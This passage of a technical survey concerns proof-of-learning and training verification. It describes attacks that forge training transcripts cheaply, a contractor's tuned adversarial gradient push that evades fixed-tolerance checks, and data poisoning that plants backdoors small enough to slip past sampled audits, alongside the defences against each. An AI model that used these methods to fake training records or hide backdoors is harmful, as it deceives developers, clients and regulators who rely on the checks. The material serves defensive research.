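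Suppose the starting weights are a distance of 60 from the stolen model and the transcript has 780 segments, so each segment covers about 0.08. Fang and colleagues set the tolerance in their tests to 0.8% of d_ref, or about 0.57 for ResNet-20. Replaying a segment hardly moves the weights, so the reproduction error is about 0.08 and the segment passes easily. If the verifier reduces the tolerance, the forger can add checkpoints, and honest transcripts will fail before forged ones do.

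Fang and colleagues tested the attack on the two CIFAR models against a verifier that replayed every segment. The reproduction error stayed well below the tolerance throughout, and on CIFAR-100 it was less than a tenth of the error in Zhang and colleagues' attack. They measure computation in forward passes, each of which runs the model once on a batch. An honest training step takes about three forward passes, so an honest segment of 100 steps takes about 300. A forged segment takes at most one, because the forger only has to compute a point on a line. Fang and colleagues report that their attack was over 40 times faster than Zhang and colleagues' in every setting they compared.

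The blog post said that giving out hashes of the training data instead of the data itself would easily address the weaknesses. Hashes would hinder a forger who needs to alter real images, but they do nothing against this attack, since the forger can commit to random data before submitting the transcript. Timestamps still help an owner who published a transcript before the theft, but they do little against a contractor who overbills, because nobody has an earlier transcript of the same work.

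The transcript includes the learning rate, so a suspicious verifier could ask about it. But Fang and colleagues acknowledge in the blog post that the protocol cannot check whether the prover's settings are correct. Honest training also uses very low learning rates at times, particularly towards the end of a run, so requiring a minimum rate would reject some honest provers.

### Scaling the tolerance to the update

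The attack works because the tolerance stays the same even when the updates are much smaller than the tolerance itself. Fang and colleagues propose making it proportional to the size of the update. If g is the change recorded in the transcript for a segment and g′ is the change produced by the replay, the segment passes when

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where ‖g‖ is the length of g and α is a constant that the verifier chooses. In the example above, g has a length of 0.08 and g′ might have a length of 0.0001. The error is still about 0.08, but with α = 1 the tolerance is now only 0.0001, so the segment fails. Adding checkpoints no longer helps the forger, because the tolerance shrinks with the updates.

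The rule also limits the angle between g and g′. With α = 1, the error must be shorter than both g and g′. The three vectors form a triangle in which the error is the shortest side, so the angle between g and g′ is less than 60 degrees. With α = 0.1, the angle is less than about 6 degrees. Fang and colleagues argue that direction matters because noise that reversed an update would make the model worse, and honest training succeeds despite the noise.

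In tests with α = 1, the rule rejected both the infinitesimal update attack and Zhang and colleagues' attack. In all five runs, it also accepted an honest model trained with a learning rate 100 times lower than usual, so it doesn't appear to reject updates just because they are small. Sixty degrees is stricter than it sounds, because two unrelated directions in a space of 270,000 dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle. A forger would need data that pushes the model at least roughly the right way.

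Later protocols use similar rules. Choi and colleagues divide the reproduction error by the distance the model moved during the segment. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) do the same in *SciCheck*, a system for verifying training in scientific research, but they tested it only on models with 100,000 to 500,000 weights.

But nobody knows the best tolerance. Fang and colleagues prove that there is a smallest tolerance that accepts whatever share of honest steps the verifier wants. If forged steps follow a known distribution, there is also a largest tolerance that keeps the share of accepted forgeries below a given limit. No tolerance can meet both goals if the smallest one that accepts enough honest steps is above the largest one that limits forgeries. The proofs don't give the values, which depend on the noise from the prover's hardware and software. Fang and colleagues also left open whether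 a forger could get past even the best tolerance. Researchers published an adaptive attack on PoL in 2026.

### Choosing what the verifier replays

A better tolerance helps only with the segments that the verifier replays. Fang and colleagues' blindfold top-Q attack exploits the weakness that Jia and colleagues had noticed in the top-Q rule. The forger places a checkpoint at the start of each epoch, on a line between the starting weights and the stolen model. The forger then runs a few real training steps from each of these checkpoints at a high learning rate and fills the rest of the epoch with invented checkpoints, keeping every invented update smaller than the real ones.

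Fang and colleagues tested this with Q = 5. The verifier selected the five genuine updates every time and found nothing wrong. If the forger saves a checkpoint after every step, only 5 of the 390 steps in an epoch (1.3%) require training. By Fang and colleagues' formula, forging takes an average of about 1.04 forward passes of computation per step, compared with 3 for honest training. Nearly all of that is their generous allowance of one forward pass for computing a point on a line.

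They say their scaled tolerance defeats all known attacks, but the test they report covers only the two that rely on tiny updates. The scaled tolerance can't defeat the blindfold attack by itself, because the verifier never replays the invented segments. The verifier could defeat this forgery by replaying six updates per epoch instead of five, provided the forger doesn't find out. Random sampling would also remove the forger's control over which updates the verifier replays.

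Fang and colleagues use the attack to explain what would make it secure to check only some of the updates. They call a set of updates representative if it contains an invalid update whenever the run does. Checking a representative set would be as good as checking every update. The whole run is trivially representative, but checking it saves no work, so the verifier needs a smaller set.

They argue that finding a representative set of updates is an open problem in optimisation theory. The verifier would have to know which updates were necessary for reaching the final model, or which ones couldn't have occurred if earlier ones had been false. The verifier can't tell this from an update's size, which doesn't measure how the update relates to the others. When a forger joins two honest runs, for example, the verifier has to find the one invalid segment between them. A verifier needs a representative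 set only to be certain of catching a forgery. One who accepts some chance of missing it can do without the set, but has to decide how large that chance may be.

### Can the final weights make a valid path cheap?

All of the successful forgeries contain steps that no training run would produce, so better checks could catch them, at least in principle. A transcript that took little compute to produce but contained only valid steps would be a more serious threat to the protocol, because replaying it would reveal no errors.

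The thief's one advantage over the original developer is knowing where training ended. If the loss function is convex, with a single lowest point, anyone who trains for long enough will reach the same model, so a valid transcript shows little about who trained it first. A neural network's loss function has many low points, and whether knowing one of them helps the thief forge a transcript is still an open question. Fang and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody can currently prove a PoL protocol secure.

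A method that always forges valid transcripts with much less computation than honest training would provably have to be unusual. Suppose the computation used in honest training varies with a standard deviation of 5% of its average, and a forger can always produce a valid transcript with half the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average, at most 1% of honest runs would use so little computation. The forger's transcripts would all belong to this small group, which might help a verifier recognise them. Someone relying on luck would need at least about 109 honest runs for a two-thirds chance of getting one in this group. These results describe what a successful method would look like, but they don't rule one out.

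Fang and colleagues also looked for such a method experimentally, giving the forger the full training set. Earlier research had shown that an attacker can influence a model by changing the order of its training data, so they tested whether any image could bring a model with different starting weights closer to the stolen one. They tried one training step on each image in turn. None brought the model closer, whether it was new or had already trained for 200 epochs on labels supplied by the stolen model. A batch's gradient is the average of its images' gradients, so reordering the images is unlikely to help.

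In another test, Fang and colleagues let the forger tamper with the optimizer, which goes beyond what the protocol's threat model allows. The optimizer combined recent updates in whatever proportions brought the model closest to the stolen one. The distance between the two models fell steadily but was still well above zero after as much computation as honest training would have taken. They believe that no method currently exists for forging a neural network's training record with less computation than honest training, but acknowledge that their experiments can't cover every possibility.

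*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists adversarially robust proof-of-learning as an open problem and cites both groups' attacks. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that a second valid path could also make it seem that a model both was and wasn't trained on a given example.

### Comparing rival records without the training data

In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2025), Chang, Jiang and colleagues tried to replace this sequence of attacks and repairs with a general account of what forgers can do. They use "proof-of-training" to cover PoL and related methods. They still described the weakness in replay-based protocols as unfixed.

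In their definition, an honest owner and a thief both submit a record for the same model, and the thief wins if the verifier approves the thief's record instead of the owner's. As in the 2021 definition of a spoof, the thief must also spend less than the owner did. Chang and colleagues assume a better-informed thief than Jia and colleagues did, one who knows the training data, the settings and even the random seed. They then rule out two abilities:

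- The thief can't find a cheaper training method that reaches the stolen model without making use of that model.
- The thief can't find data that produces a chosen update for less than the cost of the training step itself, unless the training program produces that update regardless of the data.

The remaining attacks either manipulate the training program or fabricate the data. The infinitesimal update attack manipulates the program by setting the learning rate so low that the data is irrelevant. Another way to manipulate the program is to hide a term in the loss function that pulls the model towards the stolen weights. Jia and colleagues expected such a term to be visible in the transcript, but Chang and colleagues assume that provers submit executable programs, whose workings are hard to inspect.

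Another attack starts from the stolen model and trains it on mislabelled images, pulling it towards random starting weights. The forger then reverses the order of the checkpoints. The reversed record fooled an earlier scheme that checks six statistics of the training path without using the data. Five of the statistics were the same for the honest and forged records. The sixth, the largest distance between successive checkpoints, is supposed to be smaller for honest training, but it was 0.021 for the honest record and 0.019 for the forgery.

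Their main theorem says that an honest path depends more on its training data than a path from a manipulated program does. They measure this with mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If D is the data, T is the honest path, and D′ and T′ are the forger's equivalents, then

I(D; T) > I(D′; T′)

The mutual information for an honest path is the sum, over its segments, of how much each update could vary with the data. It is close to zero for the infinitesimal update attack, because any data would give nearly the same result.

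The theorem is less convincing for the hidden pull. From a given checkpoint, the pull adds the same amount to a single gradient step whatever data is used, so it shifts the possible updates without making them less varied. Over many steps, it could reduce the variation by drawing different paths together, but the proof assumes this reduction without proving it.

Mutual information is too hard to measure for paths with so many dimensions, so Chang and colleagues test for it indirectly. The prover hands over everything except the training data. After checking the format and the starting weights, the verifier picks sections of the path and constructs a small set of artificial images that would make the submitted program follow those sections. This technique, trajectory matching, comes from research on compressing data sets. The verifier then trains new models on the artificial images and measures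 their accuracy on real test images. If the path came from real training, the images should contain some of what the model learned from the original data. The verifier chooses the record whose images give the highest average accuracy.

Chang and colleagues tested this against seven forged records for each of six combinations of model and data. The table shows the accuracy from the honest record divided by the accuracy from the best forgery, for different numbers of artificial images. If this ratio is below 1, the verifier would choose a thief's forgery over the honest record. A dash means Chang and colleagues give no result for that number of images.

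| Model and data | 10 images | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 | – |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 | – |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.94 | 1.09 | – |
| Three-layer network, CIFAR-100 | – | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | – | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | – | – | 1.26 | 1.41 |

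The honest record won in every case with the largest number of images, but on CIFAR-10 it lost with 100 or fewer. The margins generally grew with the complexity of the model and the data. The hidden pull was usually the hardest forgery to detect, unsurprisingly, because it closely resembles honest training. However, none of the forgers designed their records to beat this test. Chang and colleagues say that their implementation lacks a strict security proof. They also say that it would be difficult to apply to large language models because most trajectory-matching methods are for images and the verifier could need a lot of computing power.

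The method avoids two of the problems that Fang and colleagues identified. It doesn't replay the prover's data, so the verifier needs neither a tolerance for the replay nor a representative set of updates. But it only compares records, and a regulator with a single developer's transcript, or a customer with a single contractor's, has no honest transcript to compare it with. It also remains unclear whether knowing the final weights lets a forger construct a valid path with little computation. Chang and colleagues assume that finding data to produce a chosen update takes more computation than performing the update, and they support this largely with experiments that Jia and colleagues ran in 2021.

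## How can a verifier tell hardware noise from cheating?

The forgery that takes the least computation, of those Fang and colleagues found, works because a verifier has to allow some difference between a replay and the record. To make this allowance harder to exploit, the verifier must know where the differences come from. It can then either make replays of honest training match the record exactly, so that any difference is suspicious, or measure the differences in honest replays well enough to recognise those caused by cheating.

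### Why do two honest replays differ?

Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of binary digits and round the result of every operation to fit. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, a paper on faster reproducible training, give an example in the common 32-bit format, FP32:

(10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶

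Near 10⁸, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 8 apart, so adding a millionth changes nothing and the subtraction then gives zero. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the small one remains.

Developers train most large models on graphics processing units (GPUs), which split long sums among many processors. In attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, each group of processors computes a share of the gradient and adds it to a common total as soon as it finishes. The order of these additions varies by chance, and the rounding varies with it. Qiang and colleagues repeated the same gradient computation ten times and found that the largest deviation in the gradient averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, or 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ when attention related each token only to earlier ones. When they fixed the order of the additions, the deviation was zero.

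Most other operations already add their terms in a fixed order, or can be made to with little overhead, as long as the GPU and software stay the same. Switching to a different GPU model changes more of the arithmetic. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Nvidia's software chooses among many routines for multiplying matrices, depending on the chip and the size of the matrices. Nvidia's tensor cores, the circuits that do most of these multiplications, also keep different numbers of extra digits in different generations. They often handle nominally FP32 multiplications in TF32, a less precise format, unless the developer turns it off, so two transcripts that both list FP32 could refer to different arithmetic.

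Even random numbers generated from the same seed can differ between GPU models. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) used the same seed to generate lists of random numbers on five GPU models. The lists were identical up to a length of 40,960. At a length of 40,961 the oldest GPU produced different numbers, and at 69,633 another one did. A replay that relied on the seed alone would then make different random choices from the original run, a much larger discrepancy than rounding. Srivastava and colleagues solved this by generating long lists in blocks of 40,960.

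### How small differences grow

Suppose two replays have weights that differ by eᵢ after step i. Subtracting one gradient step from the other gives, approximately,

eᵢ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηHᵢ)eᵢ + zᵢ

where I is the identity matrix, Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature, and zᵢ is the new rounding difference. Where the loss curves gently upwards, training shrinks the existing difference. Where it curves downwards, or so steeply upwards that the step overshoots, the difference grows. Growth of just 0.1% per step would multiply a difference by about 22,000 over 10,000 steps. This is why a replay has to start afresh from a recorded checkpoint every so often.

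It's unclear how much of the drift in Jia and colleagues' full reruns came from hardware. Srivastava and colleagues fixed the seeds and software, used deterministic settings, and changed only the GPU. The final weights differed by 1.1 on average, compared with 133.2 when they changed the order of the data. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but the figures suggest that much of the earlier drift came from things a prover can record or control, such as the random cropping of images.

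### When can one tolerance satisfy both goals?

Fang and colleagues' two limits on the tolerance amount to a single condition. If δ_min is the smallest tolerance that accepts enough honest steps, and δ_max is the largest that keeps accepted forgeries rare enough, a tolerance can meet both goals only if

δ_min ≤ δ_max

Suppose 99.9% of honest replays have an error below 0.3, and only 1% of forgeries have an error below 0.5. Any tolerance between 0.3 and 0.5 then accepts at least 99.9% of honest replays and at most 1% of forgeries. Now suppose the verifier has to allow for more types of GPU, and the error bound for 99.9% of honest replays rises to 0.7. No tolerance can then meet both targets, because any tolerance below 0.7 would reject too many honest replays and any above 0.5 would accept too many forgeries.

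The verifier can estimate δ_min by replaying honest training on a range of machines. Estimating δ_max is harder because a forger who knows the tolerance can produce updates that fall just within it, while Fang and colleagues' proof assumes that forged updates follow a fixed, smooth probability distribution. A measured false-acceptance rate therefore applies only to the attacks tested.

Exact replay reduces δ_min to zero, so the verifier can reject any difference. This defeats the forgery based on a tiny learning rate, because its invented checkpoints are close to what a replay produces but don't match it exactly.

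### Rounding away the differences

Srivastava and colleagues found a way for a prover and a verifier to get identical weights on different GPUs. Both compute in 64-bit precision, though the finished model needs only 32-bit, and round to 32 bits after each layer. Differences between GPUs begin in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them.

Rounding fails when a value is close to the midpoint between two representable numbers. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of adding 10.02, 13.1628132 and 0.2 in FP32 and rounding the sum to 16 bits. The sum is almost exactly halfway between the neighbouring 16-bit numbers 23.375 and 23.390625. Adding the numbers in the order given produces 23.390625, while swapping the last two produces 23.375.

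The prover therefore also logs which way it rounded. Suppose both parties round to whole numbers. The prover gets 4.4999 and rounds it down to 4. The verifier gets 4.5001 and would round up to 5, but finds "down" in the log and uses 4. Copying every direction would cause new errors, though. If the prover gets 3.9999 and the verifier gets 4.0001, both should round to 4, but a verifier who copied "up" would end at 5. The prover avoids this by logging a direction only when its value is far enough from the rounded result, and logging "ignore" otherwise.

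Rounding with the log produced identical weights for every pairing of three GPU models, both in training ResNet-50 and in fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Without the log, the weights diverged despite rounding.

Identical weights also let the two parties compare hashes, which Jia and colleagues had to rule out. In this scheme the verifier reruns the training and builds a Merkle tree from its own checkpoints. If the root differs from the prover's, the two parties search down the tree for the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 780 checkpoints this takes about ten comparisons, and a judge with little computing power then has to rerun only one segment.

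Rounding and logging made training steps 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the prover and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier. Srivastava and colleagues also list the delay from higher-precision arithmetic as a limitation, so the slowdown compared with ordinary training may be larger.

The size of the log is a bigger obstacle. It has an entry for every number that every layer produces, including during the gradient computation. After compression, the log for ResNet-50 took up 91 to 96 MB per step, about as much as saving all 23 million weights after every step. GPT-2's log took up 18 to 20 MB per step, but each step processed only 512 tokens, so the log took up about 35 KB per token. At that rate, a log for the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B would take up about 550 petabytes, and a larger model produces more entries per token.

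The verifier uses almost none of the log. For ResNet-50 it had to correct about 25 values per step, out of hundreds of millions. Coarser rounding reduced that number, and Srivastava and colleagues saw no corrections when they dropped the last five binary digits. But a single uncorrected value is enough to change every later hash, so dropping the log for a run of a million steps would require better evidence than an average of zero corrections in a short test.

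The log also gives a dishonest prover some influence over the replay. A prover that knows the verifier's GPU can find the n values that are close to a midpoint and choose among 2ⁿ combinations of rounding directions, each leading to a slightly different model. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant an arbitrary backdoor, because all of these models come from the agreed data and settings. Searching many combinations would also mean repeating much of the training. But their correction rule, as written, doesn't check that the verifier's own value was near a midpoint. A careful verifier would add that check or count the corrections, since an honest prover's log requires very few.

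### Fixing the order of the additions

The other way to get identical results on different GPUs is to make them all add in the same order. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) describe RepOps, a software library that does this. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company that wants to connect many untrusted GPUs into a market for training. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum of products. RepOps lets the GPU compute different entries in parallel, in any order, but adds up the terms within each entry one after another. The prover doesn't need a log or any extra digits.

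Giving up some parallelism makes training slower. The table shows the overhead compared with standard software, at the batch size that gave the worst result. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains small add-on matrices instead of the whole model.

| Model | Task | GPU | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | Training | T4 | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | Training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
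| Llama, 1 billion weights | Training | T4 | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | LoRA fine-tuning | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

Large matrices keep a GPU busy even with less parallelism, which helps explain why the 1-billion-weight model did better than DistilBERT on the A100. But RepOps supports only FP32 and one GPU per party. Developers usually train large models in faster 16-bit formats on thousands of GPUs, so their overhead would probably be well above 67%. RepOps would also first have to handle sums that run across several machines.

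In Verde, the protocol built on RepOps, a client gives the same job to two or more contractors. If their results differ, a referee finds the first training step on which they disagree, and then the first operation within that step. To avoid storing every step, the contractors save checkpoints at intervals. With 20 checkpoints, they rerun only the disputed twentieth of the training, saving 20 more checkpoints within it, and repeat this until they reach the disputed step. The reruns add up to 1/20 + 1/400 + …, or about 5% of the original work. The referee then recomputes a single operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

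The client gets the right result if at least one contractor is honest, but accepts a false one if they are all dishonest. The client must also pay for the whole job at least twice, which is reasonable for a small fine-tuning run but not for a frontier model. A regulator would more likely use reproducible operations without a second contractor and replay selected segments itself.

Both methods require the prover to change how it trains. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) leave the prover's computation unchanged and have the verifier imitate it. They designed tests to find out how Nvidia's tensor cores round, handle very small numbers and order their additions. Their software uses these rules to reproduce the tensor cores' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the GPU's in every test, across three generations of GPU and three low-precision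 formats, including the 16-bit ones common in large-scale training.

Ordinary processors are much slower than GPUs at this work, so the method seems better suited to settling a dispute over a few operations than to replaying long segments. It also can't recover an order of additions that varied by chance, as in Qiang and colleagues' attention example, so the prover would still have to fix or record that order.

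### Using the same hardware

Exact replay adds much less overhead if the verifier uses the same type of GPU and the same software as the prover. The chips then round numbers the same way, so the prover only has to avoid operations whose order varies from run to run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, whose wider proposal relies on cryptographic proofs, measured this overhead for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 GPUs.

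| Sequence length (tokens) | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Nearly all of the overhead comes from attention, where groups of processors must wait their turn to add to the total. Qiang and colleagues found that this waiting can reduce the speed of attention's gradient computation by up to 37.9%. By rearranging the work so that fewer groups wait at once, they made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast, saving about 5% of the time for a whole block of the model. They write that deterministic training is becoming standard in industry because it helps developers diagnose unstable runs. If so, many provers may already accept this slowdown for reasons unrelated to verification.

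The measurements on eight GPUs don't cover every way of dividing a large model. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs split the work of each layer and then combine their results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that for transfers above 128 MB, the fast method of combining results within a machine wasn't deterministic, and the deterministic alternatives lost 64% to 89% of the bandwidth. They estimate that the slower transfers could add 6% to 10% to the time for each step, although GPUs can offset some of the delay by computing during transfers. They propose writing a faster deterministic routine.

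### Measuring the noise

Some verifiers can't use the prover's type of GPU, and some provers won't accept slower training. *OVIG* describes a protocol for outsourced fine-tuning that allows for hardware noise and tries to measure it precisely. The model's owner publishes the data, settings and seeds in advance, so the contractor can't choose a tiny learning rate as in Fang and colleagues' attack. The contractor saves a checkpoint every k steps and commits to all the checkpoints. A committee then replays randomly chosen segments of the training.

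For each replayed segment, the committee has two versions of the final weights, its own and the contractor's. It computes the gradient at both, using the same batch, and takes the difference for every weight. It then looks at the percentiles of these differences. If g′ is the gradient at the replayed weights and g is the gradient at the recorded ones, the segment passes only if

Qₚ(|g′ − g|) ≤ 3 · B(p)

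for every percentile p on a list that runs from 1 to 100. Here Qₚ is the p-th percentile and B(p) is the largest value expected from honest noise. The factor of three is a safety margin. Relative differences have to pass a similar test.

Percentiles contain information that a single distance loses. The ℓ₂ distance is 1 if a million gradient values are each wrong by 0.001, and also if one value is wrong by 1 and the rest are exact. The two cases have very different percentiles, and the second looks more like tampering.

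Comparing gradients instead of weights makes the test more sensitive to errors in directions where the loss curves sharply and less sensitive where it is flat. This is because a small change in the weights changes the gradient by roughly the curvature matrix H times that change. A forger might therefore look for weight changes that hardly affect the gradient on the committee's batch but do affect the model's behaviour on other inputs.

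Finding B(p) requires a short honest training run, for example 100 steps, replayed on many machines. The researchers used ten GPU models, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, but not the H100. They trained the language models Qwen3-4B and BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Honest errors were largest early in training, so limits based on the first steps tended to be looser than necessary later. For a 24.9-million-weight part of Qwen3-4B, checking a random sample of 200,000 gradient values gave almost the same percentiles as checking all of them and was 207 times faster.

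### How often does the test reject honest work?

The researchers set the limits on the first 100 steps and tested the next 3,000. Without the safety factor, the test rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. They also applied limits from one configuration to another, this time with the safety factor. Changing the GPU caused no false rejections in nine combinations. Changing the data caused the most false rejections. Limits set on mathematics problems rejected 1.1% of honest segments from a general instruction data set.

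Even a 1.1% failure rate matters, because the contractor loses its payment if any of the selected segments fails. One setting the researchers recommend replays 25 segments. If each had an independent 1.1% chance of failing, an honest contractor would fail the audit about 24% of the time. Limits set for the right data should make this much less likely, but the calculation shows why a verifier shouldn't reuse old limits carelessly.

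### Five kinds of tampering

The researchers tested the protocol against five classes of attack. Four are shortcuts or simple changes:

- leaving out one-tenth of each batch
- reusing a gradient from an earlier step
- computing in 16-bit precision while claiming 32-bit
- changing a small part of the input, such as one token of text or 10% of an image's pixels

In each run of 1,000 segments, the protocol rejected all 200 that had been tampered with and accepted all the honest ones. The gradient differences in the tampered segments were typically at least 700 times the limit, so these attacks were easy to distinguish from noise.

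The fifth attack adapts to the test. The contractor does the real training but adds a small push towards a behaviour of its own choosing:

g_adv = g_normal + λ · g_target

Here g_target is the gradient that would teach the model a chosen wrong answer, and λ is the strength of the push. The contractor uses the largest λ that still passes verification. Unlike a thief's forgery, this attack saves no computation. Apart from the push, the transcript describes a training run that really happened.

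The attacker's targets were 100 examples where the model only narrowly preferred the right answer to the runner-up, which made them easier to change. Without verification, 100 steps of this training changed 86% of the answers for Qwen3-4B and all of them for ResNet-152 and BERT-large, but it changed none under the percentile test. Ordinary performance tests wouldn't have revealed the tampering. In a separate experiment with ResNet-152, the attacker succeeded on all ten targets while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

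The same attacker then faced a PoL-style test of ℓ₂ distance, with a tolerance based on the measured honest noise. The table shows the share of targets on which the attack succeeded.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BERT-large | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |

Fang and colleagues had recommended a small checkpoint interval k as a defense against forgery. In this experiment, the attack succeeded on most of the ResNet-152 targets even when the prover saved a checkpoint after every step. The percentile test stopped the attack at every interval in the table. However, the comparison uses a fixed tolerance, and the researchers didn't test the proportional tolerance that Fang and colleagues proposed.

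The result for the percentile test also depends on how hard the attacker tried. After 100 steps, the push had typically closed about 0.0014% of the gap between the right answer and the chosen wrong one. If a contractor continued for a million steps and the effect grew in proportion, the push would close about 14% of the gap, still too little to change a typical answer. This is encouraging, but the attacker could only vary the strength of the push. A stronger attacker would also search for a direction that stays within the percentile limits, perhaps by exploiting the flat parts of the loss.

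### What the measured approach costs and assumes

With k = 2,000 and a five-member committee replaying 5% of the segments, the protocol added 14.3% to the computation. Longer segments reduce this overhead mostly because there are fewer files to load and check. They also cut the contractor's storage from 90.6 TiB, with a checkpoint after every step, to 46.5 GiB. The researchers themselves estimate that Srivastava and colleagues' method would have 4.75 times the computational overhead in the same setting and need over 1,100 times the storage.

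These figures are for a million steps of fine-tuning one small part of Qwen3-4B, and they don't include setting the limits. The contractor used plain gradient descent, which has no optimizer state to save. With Adam, which Arun and colleagues used in their tests, that state is twice the size of the weights, so each checkpoint would be about three times as large.

The security analysis in *OVIG* also excludes attacks aimed directly at the optimizer state, although the committee does check that the recorded state is consistent with its replay. Adam uses this state to decide how far to move each weight, so a contractor who altered it slightly at one checkpoint could influence many later steps. A replay of the next segment would start from the altered state and might reproduce those steps without revealing the change.

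The protocol also needs an honest majority on the committee and honest calibration. If whoever sets the limits exaggerates the noise, the test becomes too lenient for everyone who relies on it. In the fine-tuning market the protocol is meant for, the committee can repeat the calibration on rented GPUs. A regulator checking a frontier developer would find this harder, because the noise depends on the cluster and its software, and the developer may be the only one who has them.

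## How much of a run must be checked, and when must the developer commit to it?

If a verifier can tell honest segments from false ones, the number it needs to replay depends mostly on how much of the run the prover faked. A few dozen replays will almost certainly catch a prover who skipped a tenth of the training, but one who tampered with a single step will usually escape unless the verifier replays most of the run.

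### The chance of drawing a false segment

Suppose a fraction s of the segments is false, the verifier draws k segments at random, and a replay always exposes a false one. The first draw misses the false segments with probability 1 − s. Each miss removes an honest segment from the pool, so the next draw is slightly more likely to find a false one. All k draws therefore miss with probability at most (1 − s)ᵏ, which gives

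P(detection) ≥ 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If 10% of the segments are false, 44 random draws are enough for a 99% chance of detection, because 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097. The same 44 draws are enough whether the transcript has 780 segments or a million, so the fraction of the run that must be checked shrinks as runs get longer.

The verifier needs more draws if a replay exposes a false segment only some of the time, for example because the tampering is close to the tolerance. With a 50% chance of exposure, the effective share of false segments falls from 10% to 5%, and the verifier needs 90 draws instead of 44.

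For a transcript of N segments with m false ones, the exact probability of drawing at least one false segment in k random draws without replacement is 1 − C(N − m, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. *ReplayAudit* calculates this for ten draws from 200 steps. The chance of detection is 5% for one false step, 22.8% for five and 40.9% for ten. The simpler bound gives 40.1% for ten false steps.

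Some protocols decide separately for each step whether to replay it. If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, the chance of missing all n false steps is 0.99ⁿ.

| False steps | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 459 | 99% |

In a run of a million steps, this verifier would replay about 10,000. If ten steps were false, it would miss all ten 90% of the time. A 1% chance of detection deters a covert adversary only if the loss from detection is at least 99 times the gain from the lie.

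### How few false steps are enough?

A prover who wants to save money has to skip many training steps, because each skipped step saves only its own cost, but one who wants to plant a hidden behaviour in the model may need to falsify far fewer steps.

In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked out the smallest footprint of several cheats in a system for auditing fine-tuning services. The client isn't allowed to see the model's weights, so the replays take place on the provider's machines in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter. Because such environments have little memory, the system splits the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps, and replays one block at a time. The table gives results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using blocks of four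 layers and eight steps.

| Cheat | Share of blocks replayed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping half of the steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skipping a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Poisoning 10% of the training examples | 20% | 35.9% |
| Altering 10% of the weights | 50% | 50.0% |

Skipped steps affect every layer and so spoil many blocks, but a careful attacker can fit the poisoned examples into two blocks and the altered weights into one. The client can improve its chance of detecting poisoning by replaying only the blocks that take in data. These make up an eighth of the total, so a budget of 10% of all blocks covers four-fifths of them and raises the chance of detection to 97.8%.

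Large batches make poisoned data harder to catch with spot checks, because the data can fit into fewer training steps. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment that used 1,401 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. With their own small batches, the examples would take up at least 22 blocks of four steps, and replaying 10% of the relevant blocks would catch at least one poisoned block about 90% of the time. Frontier models use much larger batches. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on batches of 16 million tokens, in sequences of 8,192. All 1,401 examples would fit into one such batch even if each filled a whole sequence, and a verifier who replayed 1% of the steps would then have a 1% chance of finding them. It's unclear whether putting all the examples in one batch would plant the backdoor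 as well as spreading them out.

In *OPEN-1B*, a report on a language model whose training anyone can audit, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) object to probabilistic checks because a few data points can be enough to add a backdoor, and a sample may well miss them.

### Replaying the most suspicious steps

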